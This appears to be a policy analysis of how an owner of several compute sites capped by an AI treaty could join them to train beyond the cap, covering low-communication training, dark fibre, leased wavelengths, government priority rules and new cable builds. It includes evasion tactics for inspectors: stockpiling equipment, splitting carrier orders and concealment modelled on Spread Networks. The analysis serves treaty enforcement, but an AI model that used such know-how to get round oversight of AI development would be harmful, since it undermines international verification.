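Models trained with infrequent synchronization, which needs less link capacity, have performed about as well as ordinary ones, but the models tested were far smaller than those a treaty would cover. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that models synchronized every 30 steps were highly competitive with ordinary ones and sometimes better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with both ordinary training and DiLoCo, dividing the chips into eight groups for DiLoCo. At 9 billion parameters, the DiLoCo model averaged 68.0% on text tests, against 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on tests with images, against 56.2%.

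They also spread the eight groups across the United States to train a 12-billion-parameter model. It trained about as fast as it did with all the chips in one data center, while ordinary synchronization over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The comparison with ordinary synchronization overstates DiLoCo's speed advantage, because nobody had arranged extra capacity for the ordinary run. The capacity that DiLoCo used matters more for a treaty. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind, puts it at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can supply.

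The largest finished model in this line of work has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight advanced chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Every 20 minutes of training required only 70 seconds of communication. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, but it trailed on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, and nearly twice as much of it, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the method lowers performance. An experiment by the company 0G reached 107 billion parameters, but it demonstrated a training system and didn't produce a finished model.

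The Covenant participants saved capacity by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, each rounded to two bits, along with its position. They kept the unsent remainder and counted it toward later updates, which let them round more coarsely than Google did. If the same compression worked for a two-trillion-parameter model, each of four sites would send about 440 gigabits per exchange and receive three times that. Receiving the data at 5 gigabits per second would take about four and a half minutes, roughly half the time between exchanges.

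One of the two main reasons for doubt is that quality tends to fall as the number of separate groups grows. Epoch AI reads the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. *MuLoCo*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, also reports that DiLoCo can get worse with more groups, and that a different method of adjusting the parameters within each group helps. Google's newer results show little or no loss of quality with eight groups, so the penalty may already be smaller than Epoch AI's figure.

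Even the higher estimate of the extra computing needed isn't reassuring for a treaty. Eight capped sites working together with no loss of efficiency would finish a run of 10^27 operations in 36 days, compared with 289 days for a single site. If they needed 50% more computing to reach the same quality, they would take 54 days. A less efficient arrangement would still save time. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into stages and trained it on 330 machines, most of them with consumer chips, that joined and left throughout the run. The training was 63% as efficient as on a central cluster and produced a slightly worse model. At 63% efficiency, four capped sites would finish the 10^27-operation run in 115 days.

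The other doubt is whether rare synchronization works as well in much larger runs. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations. A run of 10^27 would be about 2,000 times larger, and nobody has published a test at that size. Google's comparisons suggest that the gap in quality narrows as models grow, but they only cover models of up to 9 billion parameters. Without a test near 10^27 operations, an owner might not want to risk losing months of training.

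Epoch AI expects that training over the internet could technically reach the size of the largest runs, but that volunteers won't manage it this decade because they can't gather enough chips. Someone who already owns several large sites doesn't face that obstacle. For a small number of sites, the objection is therefore probably right, and a plan for enforcing a per-site cap shouldn't assume that linking them would take months. The software still needs work and testing, but the owner could do most of that legally at one site by dividing its chips into groups and slowing the connections between them.

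Fast links would still be useful to an owner who doesn't trust the new methods. That owner could start training on the first day by synchronizing rarely over existing connections, then synchronize more often as better links became available. Waiting for fiber would then affect the quality and speed of the run but no longer delay its start.

### Why reinforcement learning needs even less

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. The model writes many attempts at a problem, an automatic grader scores them, and a training step makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching data from memory.

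This work is easy to divide between sites. One site can hold the copy of the model being trained, while the others generate attempts and send back the text. A hundred thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at 32 bits per token, come to 32 gigabits, a thousandth of the 32 terabits that the two-trillion-parameter model takes up.

The writing sites need new versions of the model but don't have to stop and wait for them. According to Epoch AI, they can often work with a copy two to five updates old. A full copy would arrive over one 400-gigabit wavelength in 80 seconds, while the chips kept writing. The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines contributed, and the ones writing attempts used four times as much computing power as the ones doing the training. If a larger run split its computing power similarly, an owner with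 four or five equal sites could train at one and write at the rest.

Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They couldn't tell whether spreading out the work was the cause or whether this kind of reinforcement learning had wider problems. They still consider reinforcement learning particularly well suited to slow connections.

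Reinforcement learning also complicates the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart favor, which lets text output through. A site that generates attempts at problems sends out only text, as it would if it were serving customers. To keep the site out of the training run, inspectors would also have to restrict incoming data tightly enough that new copies of the model arrived too late to be useful.

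## Lighting spare fiber between two data centers in Georgia

An owner can link two data centers without digging if a carrier has unused ("dark") fiber between them. WhiteFiber, an American company that rents out AI chips, did this in 2026 to join two groups of Nvidia H200 chips at data centers 83 km apart in Georgia. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent here because it calculates as fast as an H100, though it has more memory.

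WhiteFiber owned the chips, but other companies owned the fiber and the buildings. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the link uses 12 strands of dark fiber from Zayo, a large American fiber owner, and connects two buildings that belong to the data center landlord QTS. DriveNets supplied the switches and their software, and WEKA supplied a storage system that lets chips at either site read the same data. According to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, WhiteFiber built the link because its customers kept asking for larger clusters than the power and space at one site allowed.

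### What the companies measured

WhiteFiber (2026) announced on July 9 that the link had carried 111.2 terabits per second, using only some of the colors of light that the fiber can carry. By the commercial launch on October 6, the figure had risen to 136 terabits per second in each direction. Both figures exceed the 100 terabits per second that would add only a day to the four-site run in the earlier example.

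Twelve strands make six pairs. If all six carry traffic, each carries about 23 terabits per second, less than half of what Epoch AI assumed for a full pair. WhiteFiber could then roughly double the total by adding transponders. But StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* describes the fiber as redundant, so WhiteFiber may keep some pairs in reserve. If it uses only three, each carries 45 terabits per second and is nearly full.

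A signal takes at most 0.9 milliseconds to reach the other site and return. Light in fiber takes 0.83 milliseconds to cover the 166 km round trip, so the equipment adds at most 0.07 milliseconds.

The companies tested whether distance slowed training by comparing two racks of chips in the same building with two racks at different sites. Haim's *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* reports that training speed across sites stayed close to same-site levels. The tests covered large-scale pretraining, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and a way of dividing the work that requires chips to communicate especially often.

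The test was very small, using only two racks. A rack of H200s usually holds 32 to 64 chips, so the comparison probably involved between 64 and 128. Each chip normally has one network port of 400 gigabits per second, so a rack of 64 could send at most 26 terabits per second, less than a quarter of the July capacity. The result is good evidence that 83 km does little harm to training, but much weaker evidence of how such a link would perform with tens of thousands of chips sharing it. DriveNets described the link in July as proven at production scale, while WhiteFiber called the same results initial research tests, which seems the better description.

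The whole project may not be much larger. In May 2026 WhiteFiber agreed to rent out H200s from the project for about $17 million over two years, or about $970 an hour, according to Benzinga's *Whitefiber Reports Q1 2026 Results* (2026). If an H200 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the contract covers roughly 300 to 500 chips. A single site at the cap in the earlier examples would have 100,000.

### From research project to product

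The idea was at least a year old when WhiteFiber carried it out. In February 2025, DriveNets (2025) described how cloud companies could run one job across distant data centers without losing data. Converge Digest's *WhiteFiber Deploys DriveNets to Power New AI Data Center in Iceland* reported that DriveNets offered links of up to 80 km. WhiteFiber was therefore already a customer of a supplier that had most of the technology.

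On May 14, 2026, WhiteFiber's chief executive, Sam Tabar, told investors that the research was under way and first results would be announced in late June. WhiteFiber named Modal Labs, which would advise on the design, as the customer for the H200s. The Motley Fool's *WhiteFiber (WYFI) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) confirms that the test succeeded before the end of June. WhiteFiber then spent the summer checking what customers could do with the link. Quartr's *White Fiber (WYFI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives September 30 as the launch target, which the company missed by six days.

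The companies don't appear to have announced when WhiteFiber leased the fiber, when it ordered the equipment or when light first passed through the strands, so the full link-up time is unknown. One of the engineers, quoted by WhiteFiber, attributed the July result to "months" of work, which is consistent with the public dates but doesn't narrow the estimate much.

The three months between the July announcement and the launch matter less for a breakout, because WhiteFiber spent them turning a working link into a product. An owner who only wanted to train a model could have started in June, when the link already carried 111.2 terabits per second.

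### What a second owner would not have to invent

Much of the engineering in Georgia was meant to prevent data loss. Training chips send their updates in simultaneous bursts, which can reach a switch faster than it can forward them. The switch then signals the senders to slow down. Inside a building, that signal arrives within millionths of a second. Over 83 km it takes about 0.4 milliseconds, and data already in transit keeps arriving for another 0.4 milliseconds. At 136 terabits per second, about 15 gigabytes can arrive during that round trip. Ordinary data center switches have far too little memory to hold that much, so they would drop some of it, and chips at both sites would sit idle until the senders sent it again.

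DriveNets solved this by placing switches with much more memory at the edge of each site. It also spread the traffic evenly over all the parallel channels and adjusted the rules for slowing it down.

Another owner could buy the same switches. WhiteFiber has applied for patents on its design, but Tabar told investors that the company might license it for use at other companies' sites. Patents would do little to deter a government that had decided to break a treaty. Nvidia's competing system, Spectrum-XGS, also adjusts traffic flow to the distance between sites. An owner who used low-communication training could do without most of this engineering, as the participants in Covenant-72B did.

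For a second owner, then, link-up time consists mostly of installation, plus whatever time the training software needs.

### The steps of lighting a route

Carriers rarely publish how long they take to deliver dark fiber, so the times in the following table are rough estimates. They assume a route of about 80 km with unused strands all the way, cable that already enters both buildings, and an owner who has the equipment in storage.

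| Step | Rough time | Outsiders who take part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a continuous path | 1–2 weeks | One or more fiber owners |
| Contracting | 2–8 weeks | Fiber owner |
| Splicing | 1–4 weeks | Fiber owner's crews or contractors |
| Connecting both buildings | 1–2 weeks | Landlord and fiber owner |
| Installing transponders and amplifiers | 1–3 weeks | Often the equipment maker's engineers |
| Testing | 1–2 weeks | Fiber owner and equipment maker |
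| Final tuning of the training software | 1–4 weeks | Possibly nobody |

Splicing, connecting the buildings and installing the equipment can happen at the same time, so lighting the fiber would take about 6 to 20 weeks in total.

**Finding a path** mainly means searching the carrier's records. Cables are made of sections joined in manholes, cabinets and carrier buildings. A strand that is free on one section may connect to one that another customer is using on the next, so planners have to look for a combination of strands that is free from end to end. If no single company has one, the data centers' owner must deal with two or more.

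**Contracting** time varies the most because it depends on how hard the parties bargain. Dark fiber leases often run for many years. An owner in a hurry could accept the carrier's standard terms and price, and a government could order a domestic carrier to cooperate. Either way, the carrier learns both addresses and the number of strands.

A technician joins the sections by **splicing**, which means lining up two glass ends and melting them together with an electric arc. Each strand takes a few minutes. Getting access takes longer because the same joint usually contains strands that other customers are using, so carriers often do this work at night and warn those customers beforehand.

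**Connecting the buildings** is quick if the carrier's cable already ends in a room on the premises, because the landlord's staff only have to run a short cable from there to the owner's equipment. Landlords try to have the carrier's cable installed well before tenants need it. QTS (2025) announced in October that the carrier Lumen was connecting 16 new QTS campuses in Georgia and several other states. At a site with no suitable cable, someone has to dig to lay one, and this step can take longer than all the others combined.

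**Installing the equipment** is fairly simple at this distance. Only 1 or 2% of the light gets through 83 km of fiber, but amplifiers inside the two data centers can make up for that, so the route needs no amplifier huts. If each channel carries 800 gigabits per second, 136 terabits per second takes 170 channels. Each channel needs a transponder at both ends, for a total of 340. Some newer transponders plug directly into a switch, so the owner doesn't need separate racks for them.

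**Testing** starts with a pulse of light down each strand. A technician can locate a bad joint to within a few meters by timing the reflections. The owner then sends test traffic for a day or more and counts the errors.

**Tuning the software** includes deciding how to divide the model between the sites. Data parallelism usually suits a model that uses all its parameters for every token. With a sparse model, placing some of the layers at one site and the rest at the other, so that only intermediate results cross the link, can be faster. The owner can try both arrangements at a single site beforehand, so only the last adjustments have to wait for the real link.

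The run of 10^27 operations would take 289 days at one capped site. If it starts there and three more sites join after 6 to 20 weeks, it finishes between day 104 and day 177. Joining four sites in a ring takes four links, but separate crews can work on them at the same time, so the slowest link determines when the sites can join.

### How much spare fiber remains

WhiteFiber needed only 12 strands. Zayo reports 19.9 million miles of fiber along 148,000 miles of route, an average of about 134 strands. The number still dark is not public, but Zayo says it will keep significant capacity available on a group of new long-distance routes, including one from Dallas to Atlanta, after supplying the first customer to commit to them.

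Elsewhere Zayo warns that the gap between computing demand and available network capacity is widening, and says it is building more than 8,000 miles of new long-distance fiber. Both statements help Zayo sell fiber, so neither is a neutral measure of supply. They are compatible if the shortage is worst on long routes to new, remote campuses, while routes around large cities still have spare strands.

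Atlanta seems well supplied with dark fiber. In 2024 DC BLOX, a data center and fiber company, was building a ring of it around the city to connect two large data center sites. Big Fiber, which also builds dark fiber there, raised $250 million in 2026 for more routes. But competition for this fiber is growing. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big Fiber's $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026) quotes analyst Ron Westfall as saying that limits on grid power are pushing the largest cloud companies to join their campuses with dark fiber. Another analyst, Sterling Perrin, lists Georgia among the places where AI campuses are spreading because power is easier to get. An owner with several sites in such a region could probably find a path today but might not in a few years.

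Dark fiber is also easy to reserve. An owner could lease strands years in advance as a precaution, leave them unlit, and then skip the first three steps when linking the data centers.

### The wait for equipment

In late 2026 the slowest step was getting the equipment. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* includes figures from Dell'Oro, a market research firm, for the equipment that sends light over long fiber links. Worldwide sales in the third quarter were 24% higher than a year earlier, and sales to cloud companies were 75% higher. Dell'Oro's Jimmy Yu thinks sales to cloud companies would have more than doubled if manufacturers had been able to keep up with demand. Major vendors were quoting delivery dates as late as 2028.

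Equipment ordered in early December 2026 for delivery in 2028 would take at least 13 months to arrive. One capped site could finish the 10^27-operation run in less than ten months, so an owner who started with no equipment and had to wait 13 months for it would gain nothing by joining the sites for this run. A run of 10^28 operations would still benefit greatly.

Lasers, which every transponder needs, could become a further bottleneck. In November 2026 the manufacturer Applied Optoelectronics announced that an unnamed large cloud company had committed to buying about $1.5 billion of 800-gigabit transceivers in 2027 and about $0.7 billion of laser diodes for 2028 and 2029. Like transponders, transceivers turn data into light and back, but these may work only over short distances inside a data center. The contract still shows that the largest buyers now reserve supplies years ahead, which leaves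 less for everyone else.

Delivery times for switches are harder to find out, since Dell'Oro's figures don't cover them. The DriveNets switches in Georgia use high-bandwidth memory, which AI chip makers also buy in very large quantities, so a large switch order might well face delays too.

But the shortage offers less protection than these dates suggest, because even a low-capacity link can be useful. At 4 terabits per second, the four-site run in the earlier example takes 106 days. Each link would need five channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transponder at each end, so a ring of four sites would need 40 transponders. An owner might get 40 from a distributor, buy them used, or take them from less important links in its own network. The shortage matters far more to an owner who wants 136 terabits per second on every link, which would take 1,360 transponders.

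### What a stockpile changes

Even the larger number would be cheap to buy in advance. At the $5,000 each assumed earlier, 1,360 transponders would cost $6.8 million. The 400,000 H100-equivalents at the four sites would cost around $12 billion at the 2025 price, so the transponders would add less than 0.1% to that cost. Their price could be several times higher without changing the decision to stockpile them.

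The next table compares three owners who all want 136 terabits per second on each of four links. Each owner starts the 10^27-operation run at one site on the first day and adds the other three sites when the links are ready.

| What the owner has on the first day | Link-up time | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leased and tested fiber, and all equipment | 3–9 weeks | Day 88–120 |
| All equipment, but no fiber | 6–20 weeks | Day 104–177 |
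| No equipment, with delivery in 2028 | Over 13 months | Day 289, at one site |

The link-up is therefore worth attempting only with a stockpile, in which case it saves four to six months. Stockpiling also moves the most conspicuous purchase to before the breakout begins. Few companies make this equipment. Ciena and Nokia alone account for more than 85% of sales of open line systems, the amplifiers and related parts that cloud companies buy separately from their transponders. Their sales records could therefore reveal a lot, although an early order from a cloud company would not stand out.

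The owner in the first row would need very little outside help after deciding to break the limit. A provider like Zayo would have delivered the fiber long before, and the equipment would already be in a storeroom. If the owner also had its own buildings and engineers, it could install the transponders, test the links and start joint training without telling any other company.

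## Leasing wavelengths from a carrier

An owner with no stockpile of transponders can lease a wavelength on equipment that a carrier already has running. The carrier supplies the fiber and the long-distance equipment, so the owner needs only a transceiver for the switch at each end and a cross-connect, which is a short cable through the data center to the carrier's equipment.

Delivery time depends mostly on how much equipment the carrier has already installed. Where transponders are in place, its engineers can assign them a free wavelength, largely from a control room. Elsewhere, they first have to plan a path, obtain transponders and send technicians to install them.

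### Promised and actual delivery times

Zayo says that a standard wavelength generally takes 30 to 90 days to deliver, but that its own orders average about 30 days. It keeps this time short by planning the route with the customer and reserving capacity before the customer buys anything. An owner could therefore finish this planning before deciding to break a limit.

Lumen, another large American carrier, introduced a quick-delivery service called RapidRoutes in September 2025. Lumen promises to deliver channels of 100 or 400 gigabits per second within 20 business days of a signed order. The promise covers only routes that Lumen has designed in advance, and Lumen acknowledges that business customers can otherwise wait months for a wavelength. Lumen's *Wavelength RapidRoutes* lists more than 350 data centers in over 35 metropolitan areas, but only some pairs qualify for the quick delivery.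 A new AI campus far from a city is less likely to be listed than a building where many carriers' networks already meet.

The fastest offers use channels that carriers have set up and left idle. When Zayo launched Waves on Demand in 2023, it had prepared eight routes, mostly at 100 gigabits per second and some as long as Atlanta to Dallas, and customers could activate a channel through a website. Fierce Network's *Zayo slashes time to turn up bandwidth with Waves on Demand* quotes a Zayo vice president who promised delivery within hours, when parts shortages had raised the normal wait to between 45 and 60 days. Computer Weekly reports that Zayo's European version promises delivery in five working days.

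These are mostly promises, but Cogent, a smaller American carrier, provides some evidence of what happens in practice. According to Lightwave's *Cogent sees a nearly 5K wavelength services customer site opportunity funnel*, Cogent set up almost 100 wavelengths for one large customer in seven days in 2025, but the customer wasn't ready to use them. Cogent's customers typically took three to four months to order cross-connects and transceivers and accept their wavelengths, because they were used to long waits from other carriers.

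Lightwave's *Cogent sets focus on capturing 25% of the North American long-haul optical* (2026) reports that Cogent was delivering wavelengths in about 30 days at 1,107 locations. Customers kept postponing acceptance, however, because some lacked electricity or transceivers and others were still waiting for AI chips.

An owner of finished, capped sites already has the electricity and chips. Four sites in a ring, with ten channels on each of four links, would need 80 transceivers, which the owner could buy and store beforehand. Cogent's seven days may therefore be a better guide to a planned breakout than the three or four months its ordinary customers take.

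South Korea's KT sells wavelengths specifically for linking AI data centers. In October 2026 it raised the top speed of its dedicated lines from about 100 gigabits per second to 400 or 800. IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects* lists synchronizing chip clusters among the intended uses. KT will design the route and equipment around each customer's sites, and can provide two separate paths so that a single cut doesn't break the link. It hasn't published a price or delivery time. Designing a route for each customer usually takes longer than using a prepared one, so KT may deliver more slowly than the American quick-delivery services.

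### What quick delivery does to breakout time

In the earlier example, four sites joined by links of 4 terabits per second take 106 days to complete a run of 10^27 operations. In the next table, the owner starts at one site on the first day and adds the other three when the wavelengths are ready. One site alone would finish on day 289.

| Delivery | Link-up time | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Idle channels activated on demand | 1 day | Day 107 |
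| Cogent's fastest large order | 7 days | Day 110 |
| Typical quick delivery | 30 days | Day 125 |
| Slow end of Zayo's normal range | 90 days | Day 163 |
| Customer takes four months to get ready | 120 days | Day 182 |

An owner with stockpiled equipment but no fiber of its own would finish between day 104 and day 177 by lighting dark fiber. An owner that leased wavelengths would finish at about the same time without the stockpile, even though the links are far slower. Leasing saves the most time for an owner that has prepared nothing, because transponders ordered in late 2026 might not arrive until 2028, while a carrier may already have some installed and idle.

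Low-communication training makes leasing even more attractive. If the sites synchronize every 30 steps, one 400-gigabit wavelength per link is enough to finish in about 83 days from a joint start. If the carrier delivers the wavelengths in 30 days, the run would end on day 104, provided the method works as well at this size as it has in smaller tests.

### How many channels a carrier can spare

The number of channels rises quickly with the capacity of the links. The table below gives the number of 400-gigabit channels for a ring of four capped sites and for Epoch AI's ring of 23 much larger sites.

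| Joined cluster | Capacity per link | Channels per link | Channels in the whole ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites, synchronizing every 30 steps | 0.4 terabits per second | 1 | 4 |
| Four sites, synchronizing every step | 4 terabits per second | 10 | 40 |
| Four sites, with almost no delay | 100 terabits per second | 250 | 1,000 |
| Epoch AI's 23 sites | 6,000 terabits per second | 15,000 | 345,000 |

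Using 800-gigabit channels would halve these numbers, but according to Lightwave, few carriers sold them in 2025 and the equipment for them was scarce.

Carriers rarely publish how much capacity is free on a particular route, but Zayo has reported over 300 terabits per second of free capacity across its whole core network. Forty channels would use 16 terabits per second, about 5% of that. If Zayo's free capacity had been spread evenly over 50 routes, each would have had 6 terabits per second, more than enough for one of the four links. Real networks have more free capacity on some routes than others, and a link that crosses several routes needs free channels on all of them. Still, a carrier of this size could probably have filled the order on many routes, and an owner could have turned to a second carrier for the rest.

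Zayo could not have supplied the next size up, four links of 100 terabits per second each, because the total of 400 terabits per second was more than it had free on its entire network. Cogent had 2,263 wavelength connections in service at the end of March 2026, most of them probably much slower than 400 gigabits. It says it could install up to 500 wavelengths a month, so 1,000 would take at least two months even if it had the parts. Its chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, told investors that shortages of transceivers and other equipment were affecting Cogent too.

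A carrier with two empty pairs of fiber strands, enough for one link of 100 terabits per second, could lease them as dark fiber and let the customer install the equipment. If other customers already use some of the wavelengths on those pairs, the carrier would have to spread the order over more pairs or move those customers elsewhere.

Epoch AI's network would need far more capacity than anyone could lease at short notice. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), Lumen had added more than 5,900 terabits per second to its network by August 2025 in a very large expansion. All of that added capacity would not quite supply one of the 23 links, and other customers would need much of it.

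The largest AI companies already buy fiber for this reason. In July 2026 Verizon announced an agreement worth more than $1 billion to supply Google with dark fiber between data centers. Verizon will build new routes only where it can't use existing fiber, according to an analysis that IEEE ComSoc reproduces. Zayo reports in *Organizations That Treat Networks as an AI Afterthought Will Struggle to Keep* that carriers and the largest cloud companies made 95% of long-distance fiber purchases.

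Unused wavelengths may also become harder to find. Zayo reports that data centers bought 2.6 times as much wavelength capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Carriers are adding capacity quickly too, so availability on any given route could rise or fall. For now, leasing is probably the fastest way to get a modest link, but it would probably be the first option to fall short if a large link were needed.

### What a firm has to tell the carrier

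To lease a wavelength, a firm must give the carrier two addresses, a capacity and a date. Sales staff, network planners and installers will all see the order, but they may not find it unusual. Of the deals for more than a terabit per second that Zayo counted between 2020 and 2024, a third came from customers other than carriers and the largest cloud companies. An order for 4 terabits per second between two data centers would be large, but it would look like ordinary AI business.

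The American market is concentrated enough that a few companies would see most such orders. Lightwave's *Lumen retains its dominant position in the optical wavelength services market* ranks Lumen first, followed by Zayo, Verizon, AT&T and Crown Castle, whose fiber business Zayo has since bought. But a firm could divide an order among them so that no carrier knew the total. It could also lease a channel from one carrier to link the first site to a building where carriers meet, and a channel from another carrier to link that building to the second site. Neither order would then include both AI sites, although the building's operator would know that someone had connected the two channels.

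Another weakness of leasing, for the firm, is that the carrier runs the equipment and can switch off the channel from its control room. A government that discovered the plan could order the carrier to do this within minutes, without sending anyone to either data center. With dark fiber, the firm controls the transponders, so the authorities would have to find the right strands and disconnect them by hand. A firm that lost its wavelengths might still continue training, more slowly, over its ordinary internet connections.

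### When a government takes priority

Besides ordering wavelengths to join sites, a state that controls the national carrier can tell it to move other customers' traffic to make room. Countries with private carriers may have emergency rules that let the government do much the same.

In the United States, the FCC's *Appendix A to Part 64* establishes a program called Telecommunications Service Priority, in which the Department of Homeland Security ranks connections that matter for national security or emergencies. For a new connection at the highest level, the carrier must send technicians outside business hours if necessary. It interrupts other customers only if no suitable spare circuits are available, starting with those who have no priority, and it doesn't need their consent. The head of a federal agency can qualify a connection for this level by certifying that national security requires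 it immediately. The ranking lapses after 30 days unless the government extends it, but the carrier should have finished the work by then.

In peacetime, carriers must offer priority for traditional telephone service but may choose whether to offer it for data, which a link between AI sites would carry. The president could use war powers to make data priority compulsory. A private company can also use the program, normally with a federal agency as its sponsor, so a firm with government support would have some of the same advantages as a state.

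The program would also make a link harder for outsiders to discover. Carriers must keep information about priority connections from anyone without a need to know it. If someone tries to compel a carrier to disclose it, the carrier must immediately notify the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security. An international inspector who demanded a carrier's records could therefore alert the government under suspicion, unless the agreement had changed these rules.

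The largest well-documented use of the program followed Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. Fonash (2006), in *Statement of Dr. Peter M. Fonash*, told the Senate that officials had completed more than 3,000 priority assignments, which helped hospitals, emergency services and the military. HMP Global Learning Network's *It's Hurricane Season Again* reports 3,270 requests for new connections. Neither account gives the time each connection took. The case shows that the government can process thousands of priority orders within months. But most of these were probably telephone lines and small data circuits in a region where floods had destroyed much of the network, so the case doesn't show how quickly terabits of traffic could be cleared from an undamaged long-distance route.

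Another case from 2005 was much faster. After the July bombings in London, American authorities feared similar attacks and had mobile phone service cut off in four New York tunnels. According to the National Communications System's *Fiscal Year 2006 Report*, neither the phone companies nor the public were warned, and the shutdown caused disorder. Officials and the industry then worked out a formal shutdown procedure, which the government approved in March 2006. Shutting down a service is simpler than giving its capacity to someone else, so the case is better evidence of how abruptly a government may act than of how quickly it could link two data centers.

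No government appears to have publicly cleared other customers off a long-distance route for a single large user, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. Where the carrier already has equipment at both AI sites, reassigning a few channels might take days. The interrupted channels end in other customers' buildings, so the carrier would have to redirect them at both ends, and technicians might have to move cables or install transponders there. If no cable reaches the data center, one would still have to be laid, even under a government order.

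The more capacity a state takes, the more people will notice. If the existing customers each use 100 gigabits per second, freeing 4 terabits per second means moving or interrupting 40 channels on each link, and the carrier might find other paths for most of them. Freeing 100 terabits per second would affect 1,000 channels per link, and banks, cloud companies and other carriers would lose connections at the same time. The American rules tell carriers to try to notify the affected customers and give a reason, so the government would need a convincing explanation.

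## Laying new cable, from a secret trading line to today's long-haul builds

If a route has no spare strands and too few free wavelengths, an owner has to lay new cable. Spread Networks, a start-up that served stock traders, laid one between Chicago and New Jersey in 2009 and 2010 and kept the work quiet. The project is a useful guide to how quickly and discreetly a private company can build.

### A secret line for traders

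Prices in Chicago's futures market sometimes briefly diverge from stock prices in New Jersey, and the first trader to react can profit. In 2008 the fastest route that traders knew of took 14.65 milliseconds for the round trip, because existing cables mostly followed railroads, which wind through the Pennsylvania mountains. Dan Spivey, who traded on a Chicago exchange, planned a much straighter route of 825 miles (about 1,330 km). The new cable cost a reported $300 million and cut the round trip to about 13.3 milliseconds.

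Construction was well under way by early 2009. That summer, according to Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, 205 crews of eight were digging and drilling, and advisers and inspectors brought the total to about 2,000 workers. The company unveiled the route in June 2010 and announced in August that customers were already using it (Spread Networks, 2010). Construction therefore took about a year and a half, at an average of 2.4 km per day, after a year or more of planning.

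That many crews could have dug the trench faster. Each had only about 6.5 km to cover on average, which would take about three months even at a slow 100 meters per working day. Much of the remaining time probably went to difficult ground and to getting permission for each stretch. Because Spread avoided the railroads, it needed permits to blast rock and dig a new trench, according to WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link*. It also needed permits for several amplifier buildings, each about the size of a large house.

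Spread kept its secret mainly by dividing up the work. The crews worked separately, and each knew only its own part of the route. Managers didn't tell them what the cable was for. They told the crews to say "Just laying fiber" if asked, and to report anyone who asked a lot of questions. In *Riding the Wall Street Trail*, the epilogue of Lewis's book, cyclists in central Pennsylvania recall closed lanes and a trench beside the road in 2010. A local official had told them that the government was bringing fast internet to colleges.

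Local governments knew much more. Around the end of 2009, the contractor told the supervisors of Lawrence Township, Pennsylvania, that work would start in January and take three to four weeks. GantNews reported this at the time, along with the state transportation department's approval of the plans. According to the article, the builder was Northeastern ITS and the cable would serve communities in northern Pennsylvania. Northeastern ITS was a Spread subsidiary, and the description of the cable was partly true. Spread Networks' *Northeastern ITS to Provide 10 Gigabit per Second Service to Franklin, Pa* (2012) announced a connection for a small city in that part of the state.

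Another township discussed what was almost certainly the same cable at a public meeting in early 2010. TNOnline's *Fiber optic cables set to be installed through West Penn* lists the roads it would follow and the depth of the trench. Officials asked about permits, insurance and who would pay if a road crew damaged the cable, but apparently not about who would use it.

The telecommunications industry found out about Spread's cable late. The blog Telecom Ramblings spotted Spread's website only a day before the official launch (*Spread Networks Emerges, Certifies Infinera, ADVA*, 2010) and later called the cable a "surprise fiber build." Equipment makers knew sooner. A director at one of them, ADVA, acknowledged that Spread's requirements had helped shape ADVA's product (Hardy, *Spread Networks to debut low latency New York to Chicago dark fiber*, 2010).

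Spread hid the purpose of its cable well but made little effort to hide the route, much of which could have been pieced together from local newspapers. Spread was hiding the project from business rivals, who had no reason to look, whereas a government that already suspected an owner of capped AI sites would know which places to watch.

### Long-distance building in 2026

Zayo agreed to buy Spread in 2017 for $127 million, less than half what the cable had cost. In January 2025, Zayo announced more than 5,000 miles of new long-distance routes. By September 2026 it had raised its goal to 15,000 miles (about 24,000 km) by 2030, according to Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning*. To meet that goal, Zayo has to average 11 km per day, more than four times Spread's pace, even counting from January 2025 to the end of 2030.

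More than 8,000 of those miles belong to a joint plan with the chipmaker Nvidia. *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure* (Mitchell, 2026) describes six new routes and extra fiber on Zayo's existing network in ten busy markets. Zayo can work on many routes at once, so a quickly growing total doesn't mean that any single route is built quickly.

On Zayo's Chicago–Columbus route, getting permits in one rural Ohio county took longer than the construction there was expected to take. Kincaid (2026), in *Planned data corridor will pass through Mercer County*, reports that Zayo's engineer first contacted the county in about spring 2025, and the county granted permits almost a year later, in March 2026. Commissioners feared that the digging would cut the underground pipes that drain farmers' fields. They obtained a $250,000 bond against damage and the right to have an inspector watch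 the work at Zayo's expense. The county engineer expected construction to take another three to six months.

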